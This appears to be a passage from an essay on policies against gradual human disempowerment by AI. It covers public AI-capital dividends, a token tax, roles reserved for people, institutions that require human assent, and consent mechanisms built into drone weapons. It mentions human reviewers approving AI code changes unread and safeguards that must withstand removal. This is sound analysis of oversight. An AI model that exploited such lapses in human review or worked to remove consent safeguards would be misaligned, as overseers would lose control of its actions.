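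One option is to give everyone a share in AI capital. If 95 per cent of a country's income went to the owners of AI and a public fund held a fifth of the shares, citizens would receive 19 per cent of national income through the fund, nearly four times the 5 per cent left for wages. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, so such schemes can last. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, but people whose government no longer needed them might not be able to do the same.

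Under the token tax proposal, governments would instead tax the text that AI systems process and produce, and would pass the law before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but if the money went to the government, the government would depend more on AI companies and less on its people, which is the problem with rentier states. It would be safer to pay at least part of the money directly to citizens, preferably under rules that officials couldn't change by themselves.

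Governments could also reserve some roles for people. Many countries already do this with juries, whose members don't have to be better than a judge at weighing evidence. But a reserved role can become a formality. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved many of the AI's changes without comment once there were too many to read. People in reserved roles would need time, skill and the authority to say no. Keeping people in these roles would be expensive, and a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't. Ball writes that people should keep their autonomy even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth.

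A stronger version is to design institutions that can't act without human assent. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, would require people to deliberate on the most important decisions, even when AI would decide better, because they would lose the ability to deliberate if they stopped. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term problems, so that governments couldn't spend the money on the latest crisis. In his simulation, human capacity to govern falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years, and ordinary safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI's decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers follow from the assumptions in equations he wrote himself, so they are very weak evidence about real governments.

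The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the army can't go on for long without the consent of elected representatives. The rule works because soldiers expect to be paid. An army of drones would need no wages, so engineers would have to build the need for consent into the weapons, perhaps by making them stop working unless a legislature renewed their authorisation. This safeguard would also have to withstand attempts by a government's own engineers to remove it.
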